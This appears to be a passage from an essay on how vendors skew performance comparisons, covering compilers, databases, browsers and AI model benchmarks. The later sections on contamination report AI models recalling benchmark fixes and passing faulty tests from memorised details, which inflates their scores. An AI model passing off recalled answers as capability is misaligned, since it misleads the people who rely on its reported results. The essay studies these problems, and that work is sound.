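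The US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Intel in December 2009, alleging that Intel had redesigned its compiler to slow down software on rival chips and had concealed this from programmers. It also alleged that several benchmark organisations had built their tests with Intel's compiler, which skewed the results in Intel's favour. A tester could therefore run the same program on two computers that differed only in their processors and still treat AMD unfairly.

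Intel settled with the FTC in 2010 without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC's order required Intel to warn programmers that its compiler might not optimise programs for competitors' chips, but did not require Intel to make it do so. Intel also had to set up a $10 million fund for programmers who wanted to rebuild their software with a different compiler, and add a notice to its performance claims stating that the software in its tests might be optimised only for Intel chips. The notice does not indicate the size of any resulting bias.

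### Databricks and Snowflake, 2021

When a rival sells its product in several price tiers, the vendor must also choose which one to test. This choice was central to a dispute between Databricks and Snowflake, which both sell online databases for analysing large amounts of data.

On November 2, 2021, Databricks announced a record on the 100-terabyte version of TPC-DS, a benchmark that includes 99 business queries. It scored 32,941,245 on the benchmark's queries-per-hour measure, 2.2 times the previous record, held by Alibaba. An outside auditor had checked the result. The full disclosure from Databricks (2021) lists the time for every query, the 256 machines that did most of the processing, and a three-year system cost of $5,190,345.

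Alongside the record, Databricks announced that researchers at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center had compared its product with Snowflake's and found Databricks 2.7 times as fast. According to Blocks and Files' *Snowflake rebuts DataBricks’ Snowflake performance comparison as lacking integrity*, they also found it 7.4 times cheaper at ordinary prices. The figure rose to 12 times on "spot" machines, which cost less but are less reliable. The audit covered only Databricks' own run, but a reader could easily assume that it covered the Snowflake comparison too, because the two results appear almost side by side in the press release, carried by Datanami's *Databricks Lakehouse Takes the Lead in New Data Warehousing Benchmarks* (2021).

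Snowflake replied ten days later in *Industry Benchmarks and Competing with Integrity* (2021). It had run the 99 queries itself in 3,760 seconds, less than half the time Databricks had reported for Snowflake. Databricks' audited run was still faster, at 3,527 seconds, but by only 6%. Snowflake put the cost of its run at $267, compared with $275 for Databricks' audited run and the $1,791 that Databricks had published for Snowflake.

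Three differences in the set-up can explain how $1,791 became $267, a fall by a factor of 6.7:

- **Price tier.** Snowflake used its Standard tier and pointed out that the benchmark needs none of the extra features in Enterprise, which costs about 1.5 times as much.
- **Size.** Snowflake used a cluster of machines that it calls a 4XL. It accused Databricks of testing a beta feature, which suggests that the original comparison used the next size up, the 5XL, then in public preview. Each step up doubles the hourly price.
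- **Time.** The first two differences account for a factor of 3, which leaves about 2.2 for the running time. This fits Snowflake's statement that it had more than halved the time.

The larger cluster made Snowflake look expensive even on Snowflake's own figures. It finished in 2,597 seconds, 1.45 times as fast as the smaller cluster, but at twice the hourly price, so the cost per run rises from $267 to about $369.

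Snowflake's set-up had advantages too. The company ran the queries twice and published the faster run, which it said usually improves the result by about 5%. Without that improvement, its cost would be about $281, slightly more than Databricks' $275. Snowflake also used a copy of the test data that it had already loaded for its customers. In the audited test, Databricks had to load the data itself, which took more than two hours and counted toward its official score.

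On November 15 Databricks published a reply, *Snowflake Claims Similar Price/Performance to Databricks, but Not So Fast!* In the opening, quoted in Curated SQL's *Benchmarking Databricks vs Snowflake* (2021), the company stood by its results. Databricks had repeated Snowflake's test on a 4XL cluster, but with data it had generated and loaded using the official TPC-DS tools. The best of three runs took 7,276 seconds, 1.9 times as long as Snowflake's. Databricks also reported that Snowflake had recreated its ready-made copy of the data two days after the record was announced. The timing is suspicious, but it does not show what Snowflake changed or why.

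| Snowflake set-up | Time | Cost on Standard | Cost on Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4XL, Snowflake's copy of the data | 3,760 s | $267 | $401 |
| 5XL, Snowflake's copy of the data | 2,597 s | $369 | $554 |
| 4XL, data loaded by Databricks | 7,276 s | $517 | $776 |

All of these costs except the $267 are calculated from the running times and Snowflake's hourly price. Snowflake's costs range from 3% less than Databricks' $275 to 2.8 times as much. Databricks' case is better supported on freshly loaded data, where Snowflake's Standard tier cost 1.9 times as much. But even at the Enterprise price, Databricks' advantage there was far below the advertised factors of 7.4 and 12.

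Outsiders could at least run both tests and publish the results, because neither firm's terms banned publication. Some database licences do ban it, according to Small Datum's *DeWitt Clause vs the public cloud* (2021). Snowflake estimated that its version of the test would take about an hour and cost a few hundred dollars.

Databricks made a larger claim in 2022, when its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, announced a 30-fold price-performance advantage over Snowflake. According to BigDATAwire's *Databricks Claims 30x Advantage in the Lakehouse, But Does It Hold Water?* (2022), the figure came from an unpublished TPC-DS test that Databricks ran on its own and competitors' products, and Snowflake dismissed the comparison. The choice of Snowflake tier alone can change such a ratio by a factor of about 1.5. A buyer who needs Enterprise features should use the Enterprise price, but a vendor that quotes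 that price for a test that doesn't need those features should also show the Standard price.

### Rerunning rivals or copying their scores

AI companies face the same choices about versions and settings, and often avoid them by copying scores. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined the sources of rival models' scores in 40 technical reports on open-weight models. The developers had rerun every rival under one set-up for only eight of the reports. For another 22, they had copied some or all of the scores from other reports.

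Türkoğlu's data on the individual reports show that in 19 of these 22, the developers had also rerun some rivals, so their comparisons mixed new scores with copied ones. Such a mix can be harder to interpret than a table of only copied scores, since a rival may look weak only because its score came from a different set-up. For the remaining ten reports, the coding does not establish that the developers reran every rival or that they copied any scores.

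Türkoğlu drew the 40 reports at random from 64 linked in the documentation of Hugging Face's model library, with each year represented in proportion. Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each report separately and had to support every answer with an exact quotation. A program checked that the quotation existed, and a third model, Grok 4.7, settled disagreements. The first two models gave the same answer about rerunning for 85% of the reports and about copying for 82%. Corrected for chance, the agreement scores are 0.77 and 0.73, where 1 is perfect.

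No human has checked the answers. The program could confirm that a sentence was in the report, but not that the model had interpreted it correctly. There were disagreements on six or seven of the 40 reports, so the true counts could easily differ from 8 and 22 by a few. The sample also leaves out closed models such as GPT and Claude, and models whose documentation links to no paper, which are probably the least carefully documented. It includes several older research models that nobody was selling. The study is good evidence that complete reruns are uncommon in open-weight model reports, but it can't be used to estimate a rate for commercial launches.

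Vendors sometimes have to copy a rival's scores, for example when the rival's product is too expensive to run or has been withdrawn. Rerunning the tests doesn't guarantee fairness either. The French company Mistral reran every comparison model for its Mistral 7B report, which is better than mixing scores from different sources, but it still chose the prompts and the scoring software.

Google's launch of Gemini Ultra in December 2023 shows how reusing a rival's published score can change which model wins. Google advertised 90.0% on MMLU, against 86.4% for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure came from OpenAI, which had shown the model five example questions and taken one answer. Google had Gemini reason through each question 32 times and used the most common answer if enough attempts agreed. Google's technical report gives scores for both models under both methods.

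| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4, by 2.7 points |
| Up to 32 reasoned attempts | 90.0% | 87.3% | Gemini, by 2.7 points |
| Google's headline comparison | 90.0% (32 attempts) | 86.4% (one answer) | Gemini, by 3.6 points |

Google had therefore already run GPT-4 with the more elaborate method when it chose the headline. Using that score would have reduced its lead by less than a point and made the comparison much easier to defend. The headline would still have left out that GPT-4 won with the simpler method, which was closer to how most people used a chatbot.

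OpenAI did something similar in May 2024. Chan reports that OpenAI prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step on MMLU, then compared its score of 88.7% with scores that other models had achieved without such prompting. GPT-4o scored 87.2% when tested the same way as the others, which reduces its lead over Claude 3 Opus, at 86.8%, from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI's caption disclosed the prompting for GPT-4o but did not make clear that the other models had gone without it.

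### When to use each maker's recommended settings

Vendors accused of an unequal set-up often reply that each product should run the way its maker recommends. They have a point, because identical settings can also be unfair. Google's PaLM scored 69.6% on MMLU, against 65% for code-davinci-002. Prompting a model to reason step by step usually helps, but Chan notes that it often made PaLM worse while helping code-davinci-002. Using the same prompting method for both would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

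Default settings can also favor one product. melvyn points out that Databricks caches query results by default and ClickHouse does not. The test that ClickHouse tried to reproduce ran the same query thousands of times. In a test like that, a product with such a cache can return a stored answer while its rival repeats the calculation.

Recommended settings are fair when the rival's maker has recommended them for the task being tested. AMD offered Game Mode, but not as the best way to run games on an eight-core chip. The simplest way to avoid this mistake is to ask the maker. Raasveldt and colleagues advise testers to involve people from the companies they compare, or else to use settings that those companies have published for earlier tests. For example, according to melvyn, Snowflake sent suggestions after ClickHouse published a comparison, and ClickHouse adopted all of them and ran the test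 again.

The settings also have to be ones that customers can use. Acceldata, which sells software for monitoring data systems, argued after the 2021 dispute that most engineers would never match either company's scores, and that those who did would probably overspend on hardware. Acceldata profits from that worry, but the objection is reasonable, because an ordinary buyer learns little from a test that needs each maker's own specialists to set up its product.

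Each maker's preferred set-up may require a different amount of hardware or money, so the comparison has to include the cost. If the rival will not cooperate, a vendor can still follow the rival's public tuning guide, spend as much time tuning the rival's product as its own, and publish the default and tuned results for both. Buyers need to see both results when the two methods produce different winners, as they did for Gemini and GPT-4.

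## Tuning a product to a known test

A vendor can configure every product fairly and still gain an advantage by adapting its own product to the benchmark beforehand. This often begins as ordinary engineering. Engineers run the benchmark, improve the part where their product does worst, and run it again. This raises the score, but customers gain little or nothing unless the benchmark resembles their work.

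Useful optimisation is hard to separate from benchmark-specific optimisation because nearly every improvement helps some tasks more than others. A technique that speeds up only one kind of program can still be very valuable to people who run such programs all day. Even engineers with no wish to mislead have a reason to start with improvements that show up in the benchmark, because they can demonstrate those.

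### matrix300

SPEC's first suite, from 1989, had ten programs, most of them real applications. One, called matrix300, only multiplied matrices and spent 99% of its time on a single line of code. According to *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement, several companies bought or developed special compiler technology to speed up matrix300.

The technique they used is called blocking. A processor can multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them from main memory, so it keeps recently used numbers in a small, fast store called a cache. Multiplying large matrices uses each number many times, but by the time the program needs a number again, newer ones have often replaced it in the cache. A compiler that applies blocking reorders the work so that the program does as much as it can with one small block of numbers before moving to the next, and therefore fetches from main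 memory far less often.

On an IBM Powerstation 550, the new compiler made matrix300 more than nine times as fast. SPEC scored each program by its speed relative to an old reference computer, the VAX-11/780. On that scale, matrix300 scored 729.8, while the other programs scored between about 30 and 140. The new compiler had essentially no effect on eight of the ten programs. The only other program it helped, nasa7, also relies heavily on matrix operations, and the testers had switched on special compiler options only for those two programs.

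SPEC combines the scores with a geometric mean. For ten programs, this means multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root. A ninefold gain on any one program therefore multiplies the overall score by 9^(1/10), raising it by about 25%. If all ten programs started with equal scores, the same gain would raise an ordinary average by 80%.

A competitor without blocking would therefore have to run all ten programs 25% faster to match a change that sped up only two of them. The gain was real for scientists who multiply large matrices, but a buyer who expected other software to run 700 times as fast as on the VAX would have been disappointed. matrix300 also no longer exercised the computer's memory as SPEC had intended, because blocking avoided most of the memory traffic. SPEC left it out of the 1992 suite.

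Tuning continued after one program was dropped. One vendor set 18 compiler options for a single program in the 1992 suite and chose a different set for each of the other programs. Few customers would have had time to do that for their own software.

### eqntott and Weicker's two criteria

Another of the original ten programs, eqntott, stayed in the 1992 suite and caused similar trouble. Reinhold Weicker explains in *An Example of Benchmark Obsolescence* (1995) why SPEC then removed it. He represented the computer maker Siemens Nixdorf at SPEC and was vice chairman of one of its steering committees.

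The program spent between 79% and 85% of its time in one short routine that compares two lists of whole numbers. The routine goes through the lists pair by pair, treating any 2 as a 0, until it finds a difference. It then stops and reports which list has the smaller number.

If a routine takes a share *p* of a program's running time, speeding up that routine can make the whole program at most 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. For a routine that takes 80% of the running time, the limit is 5. In matrix300, a single line took 99%, so the limit was 100. These limits help explain why compiler writers put so much work into a few lines of code.

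SPEC knew about eqntott's short loop when it adopted the program, but nobody expected to find an easy way to speed it up. Compiler writers found several:

- They repeated the contents of the loop several times in a row, which gives the compiler a longer stretch of code to optimise.
- They added an early check that skips the rest of the comparison when the two numbers are equal.
- They fetched several numbers at once. Each number took up 16 bits, but the processors could fetch 32 or 64 bits at a time, enough for two or four numbers.

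Repeating the contents of a loop helps most programs that have loops, but fetching several numbers at once helps only those that work through lists of small numbers. Weicker was certain that the second technique helped eqntott more than most programs, but still considered it legitimate if the compiler writers implemented it properly.

SPEC already banned software designed specifically for its benchmarks, but it was difficult to tell when a compiler had broken this rule. An unusually high score on one program could come from a generally useful improvement, and so could machine code that looked hand-written. Weicker suggested asking two questions instead:

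1. Does the compiler still produce correct code for all other programs?
2. Does it also speed up programs that are similar to the benchmark but not identical?

Correctness matters because a compiler writer tuning for one benchmark may rely on something that is true only there. For example, code that always fetches four numbers at a time can run past the end of a list whose length is not a multiple of four. That might be harmless in the benchmark but crash another program. The question about similar programs exposes a compiler that recognises the benchmark's code and substitutes a fast version prepared in advance.

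To check whether a compiler has been tuned to a benchmark, a tester writes a program that is "almost the benchmark" and examines what the compiler does with it. Christopher Glaeser of Nullstone had published some such programs for eqntott. Weicker called the technique more of an art. SPEC's members disagreed about whether SPEC should rule on individual optimisations, but they agreed that programs with short, busy loops make bad benchmarks and that replacing benchmarks from time to time makes special tuning less rewarding.

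### SPEC's ruling on Intel's compiler

In February 2024 SPEC did rule on an individual optimisation, one involving 523.xalancbmk, a program that converts XML documents into web pages and other formats. Unlike matrix300, it comes from a real application, the kind of benchmark Nethercote preferred. Real applications are harder to tune for than a single loop, but a compiler writer with the source code and test data can still do it.

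SPEC found that Intel's compiler included an optimisation that was based on prior knowledge of the benchmark's code and data and would help few other programs. SPEC stopped publishing results that relied on it and added a warning to those already published. ServeTheHome first reported this in *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024), after checking about 100 of the records. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* gives a total of more than 2,600 affected results and lists the affected compiler versions as 2022.0 to 2023.0.

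SPEC did not publish an estimate of the inflation. The technology site Phoronix, quoted in TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results*, estimated it at up to 9% for the overall integer "speed" score, which measures how quickly a computer finishes a task, and about 4% for the "rate" score, which measures how much work it can do at once.

Each overall score is a geometric mean of ten programs, so the gain on xalancbmk alone can be calculated from the inflation of the overall score. A 9% inflation implies that the program ran 1.09^10, or about 2.4, times as fast, and 4% implies 1.04^10, or about 1.5 times. These figures depend heavily on rounding. An inflation of 8% rather than 9% would imply about 2.2 times.

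One of the affected results came from a Supermicro server with two Intel Xeon Platinum 8490H processors, which scored 1,680 on xalancbmk and 981 overall on the rate test (SPEC, 2022). Removing a 1.5-fold gain on xalancbmk would lower these scores to roughly 1,130 and 940. The change in the overall score could reverse the order of two closely matched servers, but not of two with very different scores.

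Newer results also suggest that the optimisation made a large difference to this one program, xalancbmk. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares an HPE server, tested with the older compiler, with a Dell server that had a newer Intel chip and a compiler without the optimisation. The chips have almost identical cores, but the newer one runs at higher speeds. The Dell server was faster on nine of the ten programs but clearly slower on xalancbmk. The servers differed in other ways too, so the drop doesn't measure the effect exactly.

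Server makers such as Supermicro and HPE had submitted these results. They normally use the chip maker's compiler and may not have known what it did to xalancbmk. Intel's intent is less clear. Morphy, in *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests*, concludes that Intel cheated, while SPEC's notice doesn't mention motive. Engineers are unlikely to build detailed knowledge of a benchmark's data into a compiler by accident, although they can gradually fit a compiler to the same programs by testing every new version on them. Intel had removed the optimisation before SPEC flagged the results, so the warning came too late for many people who had bought servers based on those scores.

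### Internet Explorer 9 and the loop that did nothing

In November 2010 Microsoft published SunSpider results that put a preview of Internet Explorer 9 (IE9) ahead of its rivals. Rob Sayre, an engineer at Mozilla, noticed an odd result on one of the suite's tests, math-cordic, which IE9 finished in as little as 1 millisecond while other browsers took about 10, according to Softpedia (2010).

Sayre made two copies of the test, adding the statement `true;` to one and `return;` to the other. Neither statement affects what the program calculates, so the times should have stayed about the same. According to SlashGear's *IE9 SunSpider Oddness Prompts Microsoft Benchmark-Gaming Rumors*, IE9 took around 20 times as long on the altered copies, whereas similar edits made little difference to Chrome and Opera.

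Dean Hachamovitch, who led the Internet Explorer team, replied in Microsoft's *HTML5, and Real World Site Performance*. IE9 used dead code elimination, which finds code that has no effect on a program and skips it. The main loop in math-cordic approximates a sine and a cosine but never uses the results, so IE9 didn't run it. Hachamovitch denied that this was a "special case" for the benchmark, but acknowledged that rewriting the test would make IE9's time comparable to other browsers' again.

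Compilers normally skip useless code. *the black cat of microbenchmarks* (2014), a blog post about Google's V8 engine, points out that any reasonably clever compiler would remove a loop that does no useful work. Chrome did this, without causing a scandal, in a case recorded in Mozilla's *Bug 1079384*. Someone had reported that Firefox was slower than Chrome on a small speed test. A Mozilla engineer found that the test never used its results and that Chrome was skipping at least part of the calculation. When the engineer changed the test so that the results mattered, Firefox seemed to be faster.

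Microsoft's answer explains why IE9 was fast on the original test, but not why adding more useless code made it slow. Sayre's reply, quoted by LiveSide, offers a possible reason. IE9's analysis left out multiplication and division, and the operations it covered were the ones in math-cordic. Sayre concluded that Microsoft had evidently tested the feature only on SunSpider. OSNews' *Internet Explorer 9 Is Not Cheating on SunSpider Benchmark* accepted Microsoft's explanation, and one of its readers suggested that the new feature was simply fragile.

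Both views could be right. Microsoft's engineers may have set out to write a general optimisation, used SunSpider to check it, and stopped once it worked there. Sayre worked for a competitor, but he published the altered tests so that anyone could repeat the experiment. IE9 met Weicker's criterion of giving correct results, but its optimisation failed on programs almost identical to the benchmark. Users could therefore expect no benefit from the fast time on math-cordic, whatever Microsoft intended.

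The WebKit project, which owned SunSpider, repaired the test the following July. *Changeset 90317* (Stachowiak, 2011) describes the new version, in which the program adds up the results of all its runs so that a browser can't treat them as useless. The program also receives the angle as a variable, which makes it harder for the browser to compute the answer in advance.

### Why Google retired Octane

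Tuning for matrix300 left the speed of most other programs unchanged, but tuning for Octane, Google's browser benchmark suite, sometimes made real websites slower. *Retiring Octane*, by the team that develops Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

The team believes Octane did a lot of good at first. When Google released the suite in 2012, browsers handled heavy computation poorly, and Octane's 17 tests gave engineers a reason to fix this. Browsers also got better at clearing unused data from memory without long pauses. By 2015 most browsers had made the improvements needed for a high score, and further gains on Octane brought less and less benefit on real pages.

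Some changes then began to harm performance on real websites. One was inlining, which copies a small function into the places that use it so that the program spends less time jumping between functions. Aggressive inlining raised Octane scores, but on real websites the extra copying took time and memory. Another change was to guess which data a program would keep for a long time, and guesses based on Octane slowed websites that used Ember, a popular toolkit for building web applications. Engineers on other browsers found that lazy parsing, in which a browser delays processing code until a page needs it, also seemed to lower Octane scores. Lazy parsing makes most real sites load faster because many of them contain code that never runs.

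A bug in Octane's Box2DWeb test, which is based on a physics simulator, made it compare two objects using operators meant for numbers or text. Tuning an engine to exploit this bug raised its Octane score by about 15%. V8's engineers found that the change had no effect on real websites and made it harder to speed up comparisons in general.

If the 15% refers to Octane's overall score, which is also a geometric mean, Box2DWeb must have become almost 11 times as fast (1.15^17). It seems more plausible that Box2DWeb's own score rose by 15%, which would have raised the overall score by less than 1%. Engineers competing for small leads may still value that gain.

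### Changing the test to see whether the gain survives

Glaeser's near-copies of eqntott and Sayre's edits to math-cordic both test how a product performs after an irrelevant change to the task. If the product is good at that kind of work, its performance should barely change. If its performance collapses, the product was probably responding to some detail of the original test.

In 2001, reviewers investigating the graphics-card maker ATI edited the program file of the game *Quake III*, a popular benchmark at the time, and replaced "quake" with "quack". The game then ran more slowly on ATI's Radeon 8500 card, but it looked better. ATI's driver, the software that controls the card, had checked for the game's name and lowered the image quality to gain speed.

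Someone who wants to use this method on a vendor comparison can follow four steps:

1. Run the vendor's product and its rival on the original test.
2. Change something that should not affect the amount or difficulty of the work, such as a name, the order of the questions or the numbers in a problem.
3. Run both products again under the same conditions.
4. Compare the vendor's lead before and after the change.

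It is important to include the rival, because if both products slow down by the same proportion, the new version of the test is probably just harder. IE9's time went from about 1 millisecond to about 20, while the other browsers stayed at around 10.

The method can't establish why a gain disappears, as the IE9 dispute shows. It can also miss tuning that is broad enough to survive the change. Blocking would have worked just as well on matrices of a different size, so the new compiler would also have scored excellently on an altered version of matrix300. The other eight programs did not improve, which showed that the gain was narrow. A careful tester therefore needs both close copies of the benchmark and ordinary work quite unlike it.

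The tester also has to know what software is running. Primate Labs' *Geekbench 6 and Intel's Binary Optimization Tool* (March 2026) warned about an Intel program that modifies other programs to make them run faster on some of Intel's newer chips. Geekbench 6, Primate Labs' processor benchmark, was one of the few programs the tool supported. The tool raised some of Geekbench's individual scores by up to 40% and the overall score by up to 8%.

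Intel told reviewers about iBOT's effect on Geekbench and left the tool switched off by default, according to HotHardware's *Geekbench Warns Intel's New Optimization Tool Can Skew CPU Benchmark Results*. The gains are also real for anyone who uses a supported program. But Intel studies selected programs in its own laboratories, according to TweakTown's *Intel's iBOT does more than code rearrangement*, so a similar program that Intel has not studied gets no benefit. Intel compared the process to rearranging blocks in Tetris, but the tool was doing more than reordering code. Primate Labs found that the modified benchmark used 14.6 times as many vector instructions, which process several numbers at once.

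Primate Labs could not at first tell which results people had obtained with Intel's BOT tool, so it put a warning on every Geekbench 6 result from a chip that supported the tool, even if the user had never switched it on. A month later it released a version that could detect the tool and mark those runs as invalid, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Geekbench 6.7 adds Intel BOT detection to spoof out 'unrealistic' CPU scores*.

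### Contamination and the GSM1k experiment

An AI model can become tuned to a benchmark without anyone intending it. Developers train models on text from the internet, where people post and discuss benchmark questions. Developers often remove passages that share long runs of words with a known benchmark, but this can miss a reworded question or a worked solution on a blog.

Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on any of its questions. Suppose they compare 20 versions of a model that are equally good overall, and the versions' scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point because different questions happen to suit different versions. The best of the 20 will score about 1.9 points above average. If the developers release that version, anyone who reruns the same questions will find the same advantage, but it will disappear on new questions.

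The data company Scale AI used new questions to look for such effects. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 word problems modelled on GSM8k, a popular OpenAI benchmark. People wrote all the problems without help from AI, and the researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8k.

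If the new problems were harder, scores would fall even for a model that had never seen GSM8k, so the researchers checked their difficulty. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Another group solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.36 new ones, so the new set may have been slightly easier. Two models whose training data predated GSM8k scored about the same on both sets.

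Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8 points on the new problems. With 1,205 questions and a score of 80%, the standard error is about 1.2 points. GSM8k's test set is about the same size, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, and a drop of less than about 3 points could easily be chance. The largest drops were well above that threshold. Chance also would not explain why accuracy fell consistently across nearly all versions in the Phi and Mistral families.

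Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k's text tended to have larger drops, as one would expect if they had partly memorised it. But this accounted for only about 36% of the variation in the models' ranking (measured by squared rank correlation). Training on similar problems or choosing model versions by their GSM8k scores could explain some of the rest.

Leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did about as well on the new problems as on the old, but their training data may still have included the old ones. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that Mistral had taken special care to keep the old problems out of that one model's training data. They suspected that a strong enough model can solve the new problems even if it has seen the old ones. New questions can therefore fail to reveal contamination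 in the best models when the problems are easy, though in that case contamination has probably not inflated their scores much.

A model whose score dropped could still be capable. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times its size. A buyer who rejected Phi-2 because of its inflated score would have overlooked a model that was good for its size.

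### SWE-bench Verified

GSM1k is now mainly of historical interest because grade-school arithmetic no longer challenges leading models. Contamination mattered more on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that AI companies began using in 2024 to advertise their models. Each task comes from a problem that programmers had already fixed in a public software project. The model receives a description of the problem and the old code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests.

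OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified by filtering an earlier benchmark, and in February 2026 it announced that it would stop reporting scores on the set. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task.

| What the engineers found | Share of the 138 tasks | Approximate number |
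|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct fix doesn't need | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| All serious faults | 59.4% | 82 |

These 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the full benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score at most 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI had not audited the tasks that o3 solved reliably, so the true limit could be somewhat different.

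Contamination helps a model more when the tests are faulty. In one task, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. A programmer who solves the problem with a differently named function fails. A model that has seen the original fix may use that name and pass, even if its understanding of the problem is no better. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In another task with a similar fault, the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced the setting the tests required.

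Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points. The best published score on the benchmark had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months, so recalled details could add as much to a model's score as half a year of apparent progress. This does not show that the progress was false. GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the missing details, and earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, to see what they could recall. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one task after seeing a fragment of the description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a programmer's comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a fix from only the task's identification number. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

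These examples are convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the material. But OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could recall, so nobody can use the audit to correct the models' scores or work out which company benefited most. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to abandon a benchmark that could make its rivals look better. However, OpenAI included damaging evidence about its own model, and anyone can inspect the faulty tests.

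### Newer tests

Like Sayre's altered copies of math-cordic, a fresh test for AI models keeps the kind of work and changes the details a model could have memorised. The simplest version changes only the numbers in each question. Zhang and colleagues point out that this covers a tiny part of the range of possible problems, so they paid people to write new ones. OpenAI's second version of ExploitBench instead uses software flaws from the previous three months.

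OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro, a newer coding benchmark from Scale AI with longer tasks. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a public set of 731 tasks in several programming languages, whereas SWE-bench Verified used only Python. When OpenAI checked whether models had memorized the tasks, it found fewer and milder signs of contamination than in the older benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

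The best score on the replacement's public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and later in 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated check with AI agents identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249.

The best score, 80.3%, is suspiciously high for a benchmark with so many broken tasks. By the engineers' count, 65.9% of the tasks were sound. In another 9.4%, the main fault was that the tests were too lenient, so even an incomplete fix could pass. Together these make 75.3%, so at least 5 points of the best score came from tasks whose tests were too strict or whose instructions were incomplete or misleading. Using the automated check's figures, the minimum is 3.6 points. The model may have guessed well or remembered the original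 projects, or the reviewers may have judged some tasks too harshly, but OpenAI's figures are not enough to tell which.

OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write new tasks for testing AI models, as Cognition did for FrontierCode. Keeping such tasks private would protect them from contamination for longer, but outsiders couldn't check them for faults like those in SWE-bench Verified. Zhang and colleagues tried to get both benefits with GSM1k. They kept the problems private at first, promised to publish them by June 2025, and held back a small reserve in case the main set leaked when they sent it to AI companies' models.

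## Running an AI model: attempts, effort and tools

An AI model has no single true score, even on brand-new questions, because whoever runs the test decides how to word the instructions, how many tries the model gets, how long it may reason and which tools it can use. OpenAI (2025) gave three scores for o3-mini on SWE-bench Verified, all at high reasoning effort: 39% with a public scaffold called Agentless, 48.9% in the launch chart and 61% with a scaffold of OpenAI's internal tools. A vendor that runs its own model with the internal tools and a rival's with Agentless can create a 22-point lead between two equally good models.

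### One attempt, several attempts or a vote

AI companies score repeated attempts in three main ways:

- The single-attempt score, or pass@1, is the share of tasks a model solves in one try. Testers often run a benchmark several times and average the results, which makes this score more precise but doesn't raise it.
- The any-of-*k* score, or pass@*k*, is the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.
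- The majority-vote score, or cons@*k* (for "consensus"), is the share of tasks on which the most common answer among *k* attempts is correct.

If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 40% chance per attempt and four attempts, this is 1 − 0.6^4, or about 87%, so a vendor could advertise the same model at 40% or at 87%.

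Extra attempts usually help less than this, because some tasks are much harder than others. A model that always solves 40 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 60 gains nothing from trying again. OpenAI reported single-attempt and four-attempt scores for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard for it, four independent attempts would have brought it to about 96%. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%. Astra leads by 32.1 points on single attempts and 30.5 points on four, but comparing its four-attempt score with Sol's single-attempt score would increase the lead to 43.3 points.

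An any-of-*k* score is useful to buyers who can recognise a correct result. A programmer with good tests can request four fixes and keep one that passes, but a patient who receives four different diagnoses cannot tell which is correct. Some products use software or a second model to pick the best of several attempts for the user. Their score depends on how well this selection works and cannot exceed the any-of-*k* score.

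Majority voting needs no answer key, so a product can use it. It works well when the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. In 64 attempts, the right answer gets about 26 votes and each wrong one about 6, so the right answer nearly always wins. But if all the wrong attempts agree, their answer gets about 38 votes and usually wins, even though a single attempt would have had a 40% chance of being right. Voting also requires short answers that a program can match, as in mathematics, and 64 attempts cost about 64 times as much as one.

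### Prompt wording and temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of each word is. In a 2025 analysis of what affects benchmark scores, Epoch AI compared four public programs for running the science test GPQA Diamond. The wording of the instructions differed in each program, and the default temperatures were 0, 0.5 and 1.

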